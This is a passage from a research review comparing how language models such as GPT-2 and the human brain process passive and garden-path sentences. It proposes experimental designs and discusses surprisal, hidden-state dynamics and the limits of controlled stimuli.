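The two sentences in each column have the same meaning, but the reader has to work out who thanked whom in a different way for each. The two sentences in each row have the same structure but different meanings. All four contain the same nouns and verb, and "nurse" comes first once in each row and once in each column, so the choice of first noun can't produce an overall difference between rows or between columns.

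The altered-sentence experiment described earlier changed only what GPT2-XL received. In this design, the people read every version too. The most useful times to compare are at the verb, where the reader learns who is thanking whom from the phrase "was thanked" or its absence, and after the last word. In a GPT-type model, the same points are the hidden states of "thanked" and of the final word. The claims then predict:

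| Pair of sentences | If model and brain share only content | If they also share the steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same meaning, same processing (one sentence repeated) | No difference beyond noise at any time or layer | The same |
| Same meaning, different processing (a column) | Similar brain responses after the last word, and similar states in the model's middle layers; no particular match at the verb | Also, active and passive first differ at the verb, in early layers and early brain activity, and the roles follow in deeper layers and later activity |
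| Different meaning, same processing (a row) | Different responses after the last word, which the middle layers predict | Also, the roles emerge at the same layer and the same time in both sentences |
| Different meaning, different processing (a diagonal) | The same as for a row | Both effects, each at its own time and layer |

If both systems responded only to simpler properties such as length, the passives would differ from the actives because they have two more words, but the columns wouldn't differ from each other.

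If a model and the brain both identify the verb's voice before the roles, that would be weak evidence for shared steps, because any system that uses the voice to assign the roles has to identify it first. Differences between individual sentences would be more informative. In "the honey was collected by the beekeeper", the words alone reveal the roles, while in the sentences about the nurse only the grammar does. For each sentence, researchers could find the first model layer and the first moment in the brain recording from which a simple readout recovers who did what. Shared steps, unlike shared content alone, imply that sentences that need more layers should also need more time in the brain, even when the sentences are equally common and predictable.

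No published study seems to have applied the whole design to both model layers and brain recordings, but several have covered parts of it. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) used 200 matched active and passive sentences in each of ten languages to measure how the connections between words change in the early layers of 12 models. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) cites evidence that working out each participant's role in a sentence engages the brain's language network, and that models' internal representations contain information about these roles.

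But models and people may treat passives differently. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested both on sentences with an invented verb, "blorked". People were about as accurate on passive test sentences as on active ones, while the models were reliably less accurate on the passives. The study concludes that people systematically apply what they know about one form to the other, and that the models mostly fail to do so. If so, a model and a brain could each respond differently to passives than to actives, but for different reasons.

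Translation also keeps the meaning while changing the form. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025), people heard the same story in English, Chinese or French. Regressions fitted to listeners of one language also predicted the brain responses of listeners of the other languages. *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) used representations of a sentence's meaning that don't depend on its wording, and concluded that the language cortex represents meaning very abstractly. Both are good evidence of content that stays the same when the form changes. But the translation study's main analysis averaged brain activity over whole sentences, which removes the timing information needed to test whether the steps of the computation are shared.

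### Sentences that readers first misunderstand

Passives always require somewhat different processing. Sentences that cause a temporary misreading, called garden-path sentences, require an extra processing step that researchers can remove by adding a word or two. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) gives the example "The girl found the lamb remained calm". Readers first assume that the girl found a lamb and have to revise this at "remained". Adding "that" after "found" prevents the misreading. Both versions come from a benchmark in which about 2,000 people read such pairs one word at a time while a computer recorded how long each word took.

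These sentences are useful because plausible procedures process them differently. One procedure keeps several readings open and updates their probabilities as words arrive. Another commits to a single reading and revises it if later words don't fit. Suppose a system of the first kind gives the correct reading a probability of 10% before "remained", which fits only that reading. The ambiguity then adds log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, to the word's surprisal.

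*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that surprisal from language models predicts only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the actual slowdown in self-paced reading. If reading time grows in proportion to surprisal, a tenfold larger effect would need 33 bits, which means the reader gave the correct reading a probability of one in ten billion and had in practice dropped it. The size of the slowdown therefore seems to favour commitment and repair, but it doesn't prove that people use a separate repair step, because the same study shows that there can be language models whose surprisal does explain the effect.

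*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to how much the reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure change. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found that the way GPT-2's hidden states change from word to word helps predict reading times even after accounting for surprisal. Hidden states may therefore contain information about the revision that is missing from next-word probabilities. However, a reading time is only one number per word, and many kinds of revision could produce the same delay.

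GPT-type models never change a hidden state after computing it, which leads to a more specific prediction. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) examines sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The model computes its hidden states for "the deer" before it receives "ran", when the deer still seems to be what the man hunted. The states from "ran" onwards can carry the corrected reading, but the old states remain in the context, and the study found that they influence how the model processes later text.

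If the brain goes through the same steps as the model, recordings should show both readings after "ran". The mistaken reading would persist from the response to "deer", while the corrected one would appear in the response to "ran" and match deeper model layers over time. If the brain overwrites its first analysis, the mistaken reading should fade as the corrected one appears. Either outcome is compatible with shared content, as long as brain activity and the model's middle layers both end up carrying the corrected meaning.

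To test this, researchers could fit a regression on unambiguous sentences in which the deer is clearly hunted or clearly running, then apply it at each moment of the ambiguous ones. They would have to leave more than half a second between words so that the response to the next word doesn't overlap with the period in which a repair is most likely. Behaviour alone isn't enough. Reading a garden-path sentence may change how people process the next one, but *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* notes that human data show only the combined effect of the old reading and the correction.

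### What controlled sentences cost

Artificial sentences can fall outside the range where a regression predicts well. Tuckute and colleagues also tried altering sentences step by step to change their predicted responses, which often produced something close to a list of words. In the two people who read the results, the sentences meant to raise the response did so by 57%, but those meant to lower it failed to do so. Antonello and colleagues likewise found that poorly generated text, unlike anything in the original stories, drove voxels less well. Readers may also adapt, so that someone who has seen fifty misleading sentences in an hour is no longer misled.

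The samples are small. Generative causal testing used three people and the main driving experiment three new ones, so these studies show that an effect exists in those brains but not how much it varies between people. The garden-path benchmark has thousands of readers but only 24 sets of sentences. Testing the steps also needs more data than testing content, because researchers have to compare two effects to show that a model captures the effect of meaning but not the effect of processing. If the estimates of the two effects are independent and equally precise, estimating the difference to the same precision takes twice as many sentences as estimating either effect alone.

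Researchers also can't change just one property of a sentence. Passives are longer and rarer than actives, and they shift the emphasis to the person who is thanked, which slightly changes the meaning. Adding "that" to a garden-path sentence prevents a misreading but also adds a word. If readers of the version without "that" never fully abandon the misreading, they finish the two versions with different meanings. Researchers can match sentences for surprisal, which helps with some of the word dependencies that complicate ordinary speech. But they would normally take the surprisal from a language model, and those estimates are known to be poor substitutes for human expectations in garden-path sentences.
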